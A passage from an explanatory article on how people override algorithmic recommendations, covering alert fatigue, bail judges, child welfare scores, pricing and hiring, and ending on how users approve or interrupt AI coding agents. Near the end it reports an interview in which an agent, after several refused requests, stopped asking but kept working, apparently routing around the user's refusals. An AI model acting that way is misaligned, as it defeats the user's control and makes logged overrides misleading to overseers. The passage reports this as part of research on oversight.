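The experimenter would need to make the same comparison for correct recommendations, to check whether the group that made 50 catches was just rejecting more recommendations, correct or not.

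Rosbach and colleagues note that time pressure in pathology usually comes from the number of cases waiting, and workplaces in general seldom put a countdown on each case. People under this pressure can respond by skipping a step that the procedure assumes they will take. *Challenges and Limitations of Human Oversight in Ethical Artificial Intelligence Implementation* describes a study of judges who were supposed to review each case file, reach their own conclusion and compare it with an AI's suggestion. Under heavy time pressure, they often followed the AI without reviewing the file separately. A record of the final rulings alone would not show that they had skipped this review.

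## How do workload and repetition change overriding?

Workload is how much a person has to handle at once, repetition is how often similar prompts recur, and time on task is how long the person has been working. A doctor with a full clinic may face several alerts per patient, see the same warnings all day and be tired by late afternoon. These problems need different remedies. A shorter patient list would reduce the doctor's workload without making the warnings less repetitive. A break would help only with the tiredness.

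### Overload and habituation

Hospital staff override most of the alerts they see, and the usual explanation is "alert fatigue". Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) distinguished two accounts of it in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. In the overload account, people receive more information than they have the time or attention to assess, so they can't pick out the alerts that matter. In the habituation account, which they call desensitization, an alert becomes less effective as it recurs, even for someone with time to read it.

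If clinicians override alerts because they are overloaded, a hospital should remove uninformative alerts or lighten the workload, but if they have become habituated to the alerts, it should retire old ones or change how they look.

People may also override most alerts because most of them are wrong. A doctor who has learned this can have a very high override rate and still be well calibrated. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, the danger is that overriding becomes a habit and the doctor then overlooks the rare alert that could have prevented harm.

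Some researchers build the override rate into the definition of fatigue. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* treats elevated override rates as the behavioural side of alert fatigue, so citing those rates as evidence that staff are fatigued is circular. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* distinguishes overriding from fatigue, because an override may instead reflect a duplicate message, a known exception or a justified clinical decision.

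### A test in New York clinics

Ancker and colleagues tested both accounts on records from January 2010 to June 2013 for 112 primary care clinicians in a network of community health centres in and around New York City. They received 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and cancer screening, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. The median clinician accepted 19.4% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

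The main measure of workload was the number of patient visits a year. Alerts per visit and illnesses per patient were proxies for the complexity of the work. An alert counted as a repeat if the same clinician had already received it for the same patient that year. For the median clinician, repeats made up 26.2% of reminders and 31.8% of drug alerts.

The table shows how each measure was related to acceptance after adjusting for the others. A figure of 0.70 means the acceptance rate was 30% lower in relative terms. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

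| Difference between clinicians | Acceptance of reminders, multiplied by | Acceptance of drug alerts, multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 100 more visits a year | 1.01 (1.00–1.02) | 1.00 (0.97–1.04) |
| One more reminder per visit | 0.70 (0.60–0.82) | 1.49 (1.03–2.17) |
| One more drug alert per visit | 1.91 (1.39–2.64) | 1.39 (0.44–4.39) |
| One more illness per patient, on average | 0.49 (0.23–1.03) | 0.37 (0.05–2.74) |
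| Repeats up by five percentage points | 0.90 (0.86–0.95) | 0.84 (0.68–1.03) |

For a clinician who accepts 20% of reminders, one more reminder per visit would correspond to accepting 14%, so the override rate would rise from 80% to 86%. If the share of reminders that were repeats rose by five percentage points, the override rate would rise from 80% to 82%. The estimate for repeated drug alerts was similar but less certain, because clinicians accepted so few drug alerts that the acceptance rate had little room to fall.

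The number of annual visits made no detectable difference to overriding, but this is weak evidence that being busy doesn't matter. Annual visits measure how much a doctor works, not how busy each hour is, and a part-time doctor may have busier hours than a full-time one. The study had no data on time pressure, interruptions or multitasking.

Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted nearly twice as many reminders, the opposite of what we would expect if overload made clinicians ignore them. Ancker and colleagues suspect that an unmeasured difference between patients, such as how many drugs they take, explains this. The same kind of difference could explain some of the results that support the overload explanation. For example, clinicians who receive many reminders may have more patients who have already refused the recommended care.

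To test for habituation, the researchers tracked six newly introduced reminders. Acceptance peaked early and then dropped for only one of them, a flu vaccination reminder, and patients seen late in the season had probably already been vaccinated at a pharmacy or another clinic. The paper concludes that it found no evidence of desensitization. But these clinicians were already receiving thousands of reminders a year, so they may have been tired of the format before the new ones arrived.

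It is also hard to tell whether overload or habituation explains the effect of repeats. The paper treats repeats as a source of overload because they carry little new information, but habituation would also make people respond less to a message they had seen before. When clinicians overrode the first instance of a reminder, they overrode 87.9% of its repeats for the same patient. That could be habit, or the original reason may still have applied, as when a patient who declined a vaccine in March declines it again in June.

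### Other evidence from hospitals

Earlier studies that Ancker and colleagues cite support both the habituation and overload accounts. In one, clinicians' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, as we would expect from habituation. In another, pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after their hospital removed irrelevant alerts, which looks like relief from overload.

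But the pharmacists' rate could have fallen without any change in their behaviour. Suppose they had overridden 93 of every 100 alerts, and the hospital then removed 50 that they always overrode. They would still override 43 of the other 50, or 86%. A third study offers better evidence because expert reviewers judged whether each override was appropriate. Inappropriate overrides of drug-interaction alerts were associated with the number of noncritical alerts that arrived at the same time.

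*Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* followed doctors across a large hospital for 18 months and found that they overrode more alerts over time. The increase was greater among doctors who received more alerts, and greater among trainees than among senior staff. This evidence for habituation is stronger than the evidence against it from six reminders, though doctors who receive more alerts also have more to assess at once.

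The timing of alerts can matter as much as their volume. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for another reason. The reminders in Ancker and colleagues' study usually appeared at that moment too. Some of the interviewed staff also said useless alerts tired them less because they had stopped relying on those alerts. A staff survey could therefore find little fatigue among people who ignore alerts.

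Some hospital staff have gone further and switched alarms off. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors, and 30 reported mainly negative effects. Staff ignored alarms and sometimes disabled them. MDedge describes a similar response at a Texas cancer centre, where doctors could choose whether to use an AI system that looks for growths during colonoscopy. They turned it on in only half of cases, and most worried about false positives and distraction. Override rates miss these decisions because a system that is switched off makes no recommendations.

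### Watching a machine while doing other work

Automation can also fail without alerting anyone, so the person supervising it has to notice the failure. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people work on a flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. Participants did a manual tracking task and managed fuel while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. They also had to notice any malfunctions the routine missed.

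For some participants, the automated routine detected a constant share of the malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had a constant detection rate were substantially worse at noticing its failures than those whose routine alternated. But when monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. Parasuraman and colleagues called the results the first empirical evidence that "complacency" about automation affects performance.

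"Complacency" may be an unfair word for this. Someone with three jobs has to neglect something, and it can make sense to neglect the job that a machine usually does well. The number of missed failures alone doesn't show whether the participants looked away too often, because that depends on how often the machine failed and how much harm a missed failure would do.

In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019), 96 people supervised several automated displays that were 70%, 85% or 95% reliable. As in earlier work, participants detected fewer failures when their workload was high. They were also about 2.5 times as likely to overlook a display that had missed a problem as one that had raised a false alarm, perhaps because a false alarm draws attention to the display.

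A display's reliability made little difference to how well participants caught its failures, and eye tracking showed that they looked at all three displays about equally. That is poor calibration, because the 70% reliable display failed six times as often as the 95% reliable one. If people catch the same share of failures on both, they miss six times as many on the 70% display.

The evidence about tiredness is less consistent. Griffiths and others studied how well people take back control from automation, and found that people who were usually alert took over faster when they were more tired than normal. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* repeated that study and found no effect of fatigue. Unlike the earlier study, it found that people with a higher workload took over less accurately when the automation was more extensive.

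*How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* suggests that busy people may stop tracking how well automation performs and rely on their earlier conclusions. If so, a busy reviewer would be slow to notice that a software update had made an AI worse, and their override rate would stay steady when it should rise. The paper's experiment could not test this idea because it gave participants only one task.

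### Radiologists and an AI over five years

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied a hospital system where AI software flags scans that may show blood clots in the lungs. Radiologists rejected 30% of its flags in the first year after the software arrived and about 12% by the second year. The average radiologist also read more of these scans, 10.4 a month with the AI compared with 5.3 before it.

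The data don't show that radiologists reject fewer of the AI's findings when they are overworked. Radiologists rejected 18.5% of flagged clots on day shifts and 15.4% on night shifts, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who read the most scans rejected flags about as often as those who read the fewest. But scan count is a weak measure of workload here, because ten scans a month is only one every three days, on top of whatever else a radiologist reads.

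Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the drop in rejections:

- Radiologists learned from patients' outcomes that the AI's flags were usually right.
- They came to defer to the AI without checking as carefully.
- The hospital's incentives encouraged them to agree, because missing a clot that the AI had flagged could expose them to liability.

Learning would mainly lower the false override rate, while uncritical deference would also lower the catch rate. The drop from 30% to 12% is compatible with either. Among the radiologists who disagreed most with the AI in each year, however, the rejection rate fell from about 65% to 30% by the second year and then rose again to about 50% by the fifth.

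The software also recorded how often radiologists inspected an alert by moving the cursor over it. Radiologists who inspected about 8% of alerts agreed with 81% of the flagged clots, as did those who inspected 45%. Those who inspected 26% agreed with 91%. Radiologists who rarely inspected alerts therefore had the same override rate, 19%, as those who inspected them most.

Someone who has been working for hours may have good reason to override less. Doctors find fewer precancerous growths in colonoscopies late in a half-day session. In a 2023 study by Lu and others, reported by HCPLive, an AI that helps find these growths multiplied the odds of detection by 1.60 in early sessions and 3.81 in late ones. With the AI, doctors found growths in about 22% to 23% of patients in both early and late sessions. The study did not measure overrides, but it suggests the AI's advice becomes more useful as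 the doctor's performance declines.

Working faster may have a similar effect. *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* cites an estimate that doubling the speed at which radiologists read scans raises the risk of missing something by 25%.

### Why fatigue can raise or lower the override rate

An overloaded person is likely to choose whichever response takes the least effort. Fatigue tends to raise the override rate for pop-up alerts, because dismissing them is easiest, and to lower it for reports awaiting a signature or requests from AI agents, because approving them is easiest. Presentation slides published by the National Academies make a similar point about automation in general: people with a high workload will use automation they don't trust.

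Reading advice also takes effort, so people who already have an answer may find it easiest to ignore the AI. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites research in which people took less advice from algorithms when the advice was harder to process. The paper proposes that people who consider themselves experts find it tiring to keep judging whether to trust an AI, and would accept more of its advice if the AI stayed silent when unsure.

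A simple model shows how the easiest response changes override figures. Suppose each decision has two options, the AI is right 80% of the time, and a rested person overrides 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of correct ones. When tired, the person gives the easiest response to half of the recommendations without reading them and handles the other half as before.

| | Catch rate | False override rate | Override rate | Final accuracy |
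|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | 80% | 10% | 24% | 88% |
| Tired, and dismissing is easiest | 90% | 55% | 62% | 54% |
| Tired, and approving is easiest | 40% | 5% | 12% | 84% |

Fatigue more than doubles the override rate in one case and halves it in the other. But in both cases, the gap between the catch rate and the false override rate shrinks from 70 percentage points to 35, because the person judges only half as many recommendations.

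Automatic dismissal does so much damage here because most of the recommendations are right, whereas many hospital alerts are wrong. If only 10% of the alerts were right, the same habit of dismissing half of them unread would raise accuracy from 81% to about 86%. But it would also raise the share of correct warnings overridden from 10% to 55%, and the harm could far outweigh the gain in accuracy if one of those warnings concerned a fatal allergy.

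### Ten cases an hour or forty

Suppose a reviewer checks an AI's decisions before they take effect, and approving is the easiest response. The AI is wrong 5% of the time, and the reviewer overrides 2% of its correct decisions regardless of workload. The reviewer catches 80% of the errors at 10 cases an hour, but only 40% at 40 cases an hour.

| | 10 cases an hour | 40 cases an hour |
|---|---|---|
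| Override rate | (5% × 0.8) + (95% × 0.02) = 5.9% | (5% × 0.4) + (95% × 0.02) = 3.9% |
| Overrides per hour | 0.59 | 1.56 |
| Errors caught per hour | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Errors missed per hour | 0.1 | 1.2 |

The override rate falls by only two percentage points, but the reviewer misses twelve times as many errors per hour, because four times as many errors come in and the reviewer misses three times as large a share of them. A manager who counted overrides or caught errors per hour would see both go up and might think that the reviewer had become more vigilant.

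The override rate could instead fall to 3.9% because the AI improved. If the AI were wrong only 2.4% of the time and the reviewer still caught 80% of its errors at 40 cases an hour, the reviewer would override 3.9% of recommendations and miss about 0.2 errors an hour instead of 1.2.

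## When overrides in hospitals, courts and firms are checked, were they right?

Researchers usually know which recommendations were wrong in an experiment, but in real workplaces they often can't tell, because the decision prevents them from seeing the outcome they need. If a judge jails a defendant whom an algorithm recommended releasing, nobody learns whether that person would have returned to court, just as nobody learns how long a rejected job applicant would have stayed in the job. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the outcome, or "label", is visible only for cases that received a particular decision.

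*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies bail decisions in a large American city where an algorithm recommends releasing or detaining each defendant before trial. The algorithm recommended release for about 84% of defendants. The table shows what the judges then did.

| Recommendation | Judge's decision | Defendants per 100 | Is the defendant's conduct on release known? |
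|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | 74 | Yes |
| Release | Detain | 10 | No |
| Detain | Release | 9 | Yes |
| Detain | Detain | 7 | No |

The judges overrode about 18% of recommendations, and more than half of those overrides put someone in jail. Researchers can't tell from known outcomes whom the judges jailed by mistake, only whom they released by mistake, because no one can observe how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. Guessing the missing outcomes doesn't help much. Angelova and colleagues assumed first that every jailed defendant would have behaved well, and then that every one would have misbehaved. Depending on the assumption, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0% to 98%.

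Researchers have four ways to judge whether overrides were right. Experts can review each case and say what the right decision was, though they may disagree or share the decision-maker's mistakes. Where a court assigns cases more or less at random, researchers can compare judges who received similar cases but decided them differently. When a software fault produces wrong recommendations, researchers can use them as they would errors seeded on purpose. A firm can block some overrides at random and compare the results with those of the overrides it allowed.

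### Medication alerts

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of the warnings that hospital software gives when a doctor prescribes a drug. Doctors overrode 46% to 96% of these warnings, depending on the study. In most of the studies, pharmacists, doctors or nurses then reviewed the overrides. The ranges below come from the individual results listed in the review, and a few differ from the ranges in its summary.

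| Kind of alert | Override rate | Overrides that reviewers judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–91% | 83–100% |
| Duplicate drug | 29–96% | 82–98% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56–96% | 0–84% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 12–88% |

The override rate is a poor guide to whether overrides were appropriate. In one study, by Nanji and others, doctors overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of kidney alerts. Reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney overrides.

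Reviewers generally judged whether an override was "appropriate" by comparing the doctor's stated reason with published guidelines and the patient's chart, so an override could be appropriate even when the alert was correct. For example, if an alert correctly warns that two drugs together can damage the kidneys, a doctor who prescribes both but orders regular blood tests may have overridden it appropriately. The percentages in the table can therefore differ from override precision. They also cover only the alerts that doctors overrode, so they can't measure how many correct alerts doctors accepted.

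Reviewers in these studies agreed closely, with kappa scores from 0.79 to 0.97 (0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement). But the teams had refined their criteria until everyone accepted them, so the scores mainly show that reviewers applied the same rules consistently. Two studies by Nanji and others had kappas of 0.89 and 0.96, yet reviewers approved of 12% of the drug-interaction overrides in one and 62% in the other. The settings may have differed, or one team may have been stricter.

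In the Seoul emergency department described earlier, Park and colleagues judged both the alerts and the doctors' responses. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse decided whether each of the 382 alerts suited the patient's condition.

| | Doctor overrode the alert | Doctor accepted the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Alert suited the patient | 15 | 13 |
| Alert did not suit the patient | 340 | 14 |

Of the doctors' 355 overrides, 340 were correct, an override precision of 96%. The doctors also overrode 96% of the unsuitable alerts (the catch rate), but they overrode 15 of the 28 suitable ones, a false override rate of 54%. Because there were only 28 suitable alerts, the true false override rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to 70%.

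The high precision is due more to the alerts than to the doctors' judgment. Since 93% of the alerts were unsuitable, overriding alerts at random would have given a precision of 93%. Reviewers approved of the doctors' response in 353 cases, and dismissing every alert unread would have been right in 354. But it would also have meant ignoring all 28 suitable warnings, which could matter far more than the extra right answer.

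The Seoul reviewers agreed less closely, with a kappa of 0.47 for the alerts and 0.28 for the responses. These scores make agreement look lower than it was, because chance agreement is high when nearly every case falls into one category. If each reviewer called 93% of alerts unsuitable, two reviewers judging at random would agree 87% of the time, so a kappa of 0.47 would correspond to agreement on about 93% of alerts. They would still have disagreed on about 26 alerts, almost as many as the 28 that the group eventually called suitable. The false override rate is therefore less certain than the precision.

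*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* examined a larger and more recent dataset of 101,492 allergy alerts from 2023 at a hospital in Birmingham, Alabama. Doctors overrode 98.9% of them. Experts did not review these overrides, but in 70% of cases the patient had already received the drug, which suggests that many of the warnings were false alarms. Only 9.7% of the alerts concerned the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, and the rest concerned related drugs.

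The doctors overrode 98.9% of alerts about drugs that the patient had already taken and 98.8% of the others. If they had been checking each patient's history, we would expect a larger difference. Severity made little difference either, as they overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions. Physicians at the hospital said informally that they often expected false alarms and dismissed them by picking a meaningless reason, such as the default option. Most of the overrides may have been right, but the doctors don't seem to have identified the alerts they should have followed.

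Earlier use of a drug doesn't prove that it is safe for the patient. In about 52% of the alerts, the patient had received the drug after a doctor or nurse recorded the allergy, which is fairly good evidence of tolerance. In another 18%, the patient had received it only before the allergy was recorded, and that dose may have caused the reaction.

There is little evidence on whether overrides harm patients. Five of the 23 studies in Poly and colleagues' review examined adverse drug events, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more such events. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018) found only one study that reported patient outcomes after allergy alerts, and in that study overridden alerts seldom led to harm. Both findings could be true if harm is rare overall but concentrated among inappropriate overrides.

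Most of these alerts come from fixed rules, such as "warn if the dose exceeds this limit", rather than from machine learning. Légat and colleagues describe most allergy-checking systems as rule-based, and the Seoul system used commercial rules that took little account of the individual patient. We therefore can't assume that override precision would be as high as in Seoul for AI systems that learn from data. In the sepsis experiment described earlier, for example, many overrides led to a plan that specialists had scored highest, but many others did not.

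### Bail judges

Angelova and colleagues had records of 37,855 cases decided by 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. Before each decision, the judge received a report with scores from 1 to 6 for the defendant's risk of missing a court date and risk of a new arrest. The report also contained facts that the algorithm did not use, such as details of the charge, whether the defendant was homeless, and any concerns from a pretrial officer. Judges generally decided from this report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes.

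A judge who jails more people will usually have less misconduct among those released, even without any skill at predicting who will misbehave. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared that judge's choices with releasing the 80% that the algorithm rated least risky. A judge who is stricter than the algorithm but ranks defendants in the same order would do exactly as well as the algorithm in this comparison.

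This comparison requires an estimate of how everyone in the algorithm's chosen group would have behaved if released, including the defendants whom judges jailed. This is possible because defendants are assigned to judges almost at random. Suppose three judges receive similar groups of low-risk defendants and release 85%, 90% and 95% of them. A researcher can plot the defendants' misconduct rate against the release rate for each judge, then extend the line to a 100% release rate to estimate misconduct for the whole group. Some judges already released nearly everyone with a low score, so the line didn't need to extend far.

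By this method, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done at the same release rates. An estimated 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, though that estimate has a large margin of error. Overall, the judges' choices raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

The paper's averages also allow a rough calculation of override precision, in which a recommendation to detain counts as wrong if the defendant would have behaved well, and a recommendation to release counts as wrong if the defendant would have misbehaved.

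| Override | Estimated precision | Precision if judges had chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing someone the algorithm recommended detaining | 71% | 81% |
| Jailing someone the algorithm recommended releasing | 10% | 14% |

Both kinds of override appear slightly worse than chance, though neither gap is certain on its own. The 71% does not show skill, because most defendants behave well on release, including most of those with the highest scores. The rule that overriding helps when precision exceeds one half would therefore imply releasing everyone. It holds only if a needless detention does exactly as much harm as a missed court date or a new crime. Comparing judges with the algorithm at the same release rate avoids having to weigh those harms against each other.

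Different goals probably don't explain why the judges did worse than the algorithm. Judges might care more about violent crime than about missed hearings, for example, but when the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse. In every group of defendants the researchers examined, whether defined by race, age, education or severity of charge, at least 74% of judges did worse. The law in this city also tells bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so they are not supposed to pursue other goals.

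Some of the harsh overrides may not have been deliberate, because the researchers counted a defendant who could not pay bail as detained. A judge who set bail expecting the defendant to pay would have meant to follow the recommendation to release. The judges who did worse used money bail more often, by about 10 percentage points, and did particularly badly when they used it.

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. This was probably not just luck, since a judge's results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half. How often a judge overrode the algorithm did not predict how well they did, and neither did experience, sex, race or political party. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. (The researchers put judges in this group unless there was at least a 90% probability that they did worse than the algorithm,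 so it includes some who probably did.)

Judges in both groups used the algorithm's inputs in nearly the same way. The researchers trained a model to predict each group's decisions from those inputs alone. The better judges outperformed the model of their decisions, so they seem to have gained something from facts that the algorithm lacked. The other judges did worse than their model, so they would have done better by consistently following their usual response to those inputs.

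The less successful judges were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, these judges also released 5.6 percentage points fewer of the unrelated defendants they saw in the next four shifts. The better judges showed no detectable change. In a survey of 28 judges, the better ones gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

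Pressure can also change how often people override recommendations without improving the results. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, but misconduct changed little. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for a decision. For example, a judge may find it easier to defend a release that goes badly if the algorithm recommended it.

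### A faulty child welfare score

Staff at the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has shown them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from county records. If the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home is high enough, the tool marks the case as a "mandatory" investigation, and staff need a supervisor's approval to close it.

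For some time after its launch, the tool treated some facts in a family's history as zero because of a software fault. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen. Their data covered 11,802 reports that staff were not legally required to investigate.

Staff overrode the tool by not investigating 34% of all the cases it marked as mandatory and 43% of those it marked in error. The difference suggests a modest ability to spot the errors. If 10% of the marks were wrong, for example, about 13% of the overrides would have been of wrong marks. Some of the other overrides may also have been right, because a correctly calculated mark can still be a poor guide to a particular family.

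Staff did much better when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. After visiting, investigators opened a case for more than half of the families with underestimated scores and 15% of the others. These outcomes are also subject to selective labels, because nobody visited the families whose reports staff had closed. But they suggest that staff were finding real problems that the displayed score had missed.

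Staff were unusually well placed to correct this fault. They could hear the caller's account and look up the correct family history in the county's database, and many had made these decisions for years without a score. An error in the database itself would have been much harder to spot. Staff could also have overridden a wrong score without noticing the error, by reading the file and ignoring the score.

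Before the tool arrived, staff investigated 58% of the cases that would have qualified as mandatory. Afterwards they investigated 71%, which suggests that they did not simply ignore it. Yet among these cases, the rate was about the same whether the displayed score was correct or far too low. This may be because the tool prompted staff to read the records more carefully, but the data can't confirm it.

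### Merchants and pricing managers

Firms can run experiments that courts and child welfare agencies could not ethically run. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports one at a car parts retailer. The firm's software flagged products for removal from particular stores, but merchants could keep them. For each product, the firm randomly selected some stores where it would follow the software and let merchants decide in the others. Profits at both sets of stores were visible, so there were no missing outcomes to estimate.

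The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. Overrides increased profitability for products in the growth stage, when sales are rising, but reduced it for mature and declining products. This is possibly because a growing product has a short sales history for the software to learn from, while a merchant may know why customers are starting to buy it. Merchants may keep an older product out of habit or hope, even though its sales record already contains most of the relevant information.

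*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments in which the online fashion retailer Zalando tested overrides of its pricing algorithm. Managers could replace the algorithm's price with a lower one. They followed fashion trends that were hard to turn into data, but they applied the same discount in every country, while the algorithm could adjust prices to each market.

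The first experiment covered about 32,000 products. The researchers used the predicted difference in profit margin between the manager's price and the algorithm's to identify the overrides most likely to do badly, then blocked a random selection of them. Profits rose significantly. The second experiment covered about 650,000 products and blocked every override in the treatment group. Revenue fell, and profits did not change significantly.

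That average combined good and bad overrides. Those that the researchers predicted would do well did increase profits. Blocking those they predicted would do badly again appeared to help, but the result was no longer statistically significant, probably because there were fewer of them. The fall in revenue is weak evidence in the managers' favor, since their overrides could only lower prices, and lower prices tend to increase sales whether or not they increase profits.

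### Hiring managers

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that gave job applicants an online test. An algorithm turned the answers into a green, yellow or red rating, from best to worst, and managers could hire whomever they liked. The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired an applicant while a higher-rated one went unhired. The number of exceptions, divided by the largest number possible with those applicants, averaged 22%.

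Hoffman and colleagues found that managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation above average hired people who stayed 6% to 7% less time. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something useful, those who made more of them should have hired better people. Turnover was expensive for these firms because half of the workers left within about three months, after spending their first several weeks in paid training.

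Selective labels are a problem here too, since nobody knows how long an unhired applicant would have stayed in the job. But firms sometimes hired applicants they had passed over in an earlier month. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds managers had hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows stayed about 12% longer. Greens passed over for yellows stayed only 4% longer than those yellows, a difference that could be due to chance. Applicants who are still available months later may not be typical of everyone rejected, although the researchers found no link between the delay and how long someone stayed.

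The firms recorded output per hour for about a quarter of the workers. In that group, managers who made more exceptions did not hire more productive people, which suggests they weren't trading length of service for productivity. A more serious objection is that the data don't include job offers. If every green applicant turned down an offer, a manager who then hired a yellow one would appear to have made an exception. The results held in groups with at least as many green applicants as vacancies, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

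In this study, unlike the bail study, people who overrode more often got worse results. The difference may come from the recommendations, the people or the methods. Whatever the cause, a firm can't assume that its most frequent overriders are its worst decision-makers.

### Did people choose better than chance?

Override precision is hard to compare across these settings because the share of wrong recommendations varies so much. Someone who overrides at random has a precision equal to that share, so dividing actual precision by it shows how much better than chance people chose. This ratio also equals the catch rate divided by the override rate, so it can be calculated for the child welfare marks even without knowing how many were wrong.

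| Override | Precision relative to chance | What people could know that the system did not use |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing against the bail algorithm | 0.9 | Details of the charge, homelessness, an officer's concerns |
| Jailing against the bail algorithm | 0.7 | The same |
| Allergy alerts in Birmingham | 1.0 | Whether the patient had tolerated the drug |
| Medication alerts in Seoul | 1.03 | The patient's condition and the purpose of treatment |
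| Wrong "mandatory" marks in Allegheny County | 1.3 | The call and the correct family history |

The Birmingham figure treats every alert about a previously used drug as wrong. The Seoul figure could not have exceeded 1.08 because 93% of the alerts were wrong. It therefore doesn't show that the doctors there were less perceptive than the child welfare staff. The retail and hiring studies have no comparable figure because they measured profits and length of service rather than whether the recommendations were right.

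People had extra information in every setting, but it helped them only in some. The Allegheny staff could consult correct versions of the facts that the tool had wrong. Merchants may have known something about growing products that past sales could not show. Most bail judges also had facts that the algorithm lacked, but many of those facts were poor predictors. The judges received little feedback that could have taught them this, because a judge never finds out whether a jailed defendant would have behaved well.

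The argument against letting people override recommendations is strongest in bail, hiring and the sale of mature products, where overrides made results worse on average. Discretion can also make decisions inconsistent, as when two similar defendants are treated differently because one appeared in court after a frightening case.

But removing all discretion would also prevent good overrides. A tenth of the bail judges did better than the algorithm, and Zalando gained from the overrides it had predicted would do well. Zalando's method of blocking only the least promising overrides may be better than allowing or forbidding them all. Choosing which people may override is harder than choosing which overrides to allow, because Angelova and colleagues' estimates were too imprecise to classify each judge reliably.

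Average results can also miss the value of preventing rare disasters. *Believing in Analytics*, by Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, mentions unsupervised pricing algorithms that listed a textbook at $23 million and thousands of products at £0.01. The one-penny prices cost many small sellers up to £100,000. Discretion that cost a firm 6% of its profits every year would still be worth having if, once a decade, it prevented a loss of more than 60% of a year's profits.

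Simple limits could prevent some of these failures with less effort. Zalando's algorithm, for instance, caps the discount and the price change from one week to the next. But a limit catches only the kinds of error that someone anticipated. The Allegheny tool's faulty scores all fell within the normal range of 1 to 20, so a limit on the score would not have stopped them.

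## What do approvals and interruptions of AI agents show?

Overriding an AI agent is less final than rejecting a recommended dose, because an agent carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching files, editing them and running commands. If a user refuses one command, the agent chooses what to try next and may pursue the same aim another way. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports an interview with a practitioner who had refused several of an agent's requests while debugging. The agent eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the practitioner felt that it had found a way around the refusals. A log of that session would contain several overrides, even if the agent ended up doing what the user had tried to prevent.

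Users can also override an agent at several levels, and the override rate has a different denominator at each. One level is the turn, which is the agent's work between one user message and the next.

| What the user does | What the user overrides | Share of what? |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses a permission prompt | One action | Prompts |
| Rejects a plan | A proposed approach | Plans |
| Interrupts the agent | Whatever it is doing at that moment | Turns |
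| Asks for corrections afterwards | Finished work | Turns |

A user can also grant standing permission, which lets the agent take some or all actions without asking. Those actions no longer count toward the override rate, and a user who permits all actions this way has no override rate for single actions.

### Commands and plans

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's AI coding agent approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission to act but reject 39% of its plans. Anthropic suggests that many users approve the requests by reflex and review plans more carefully.

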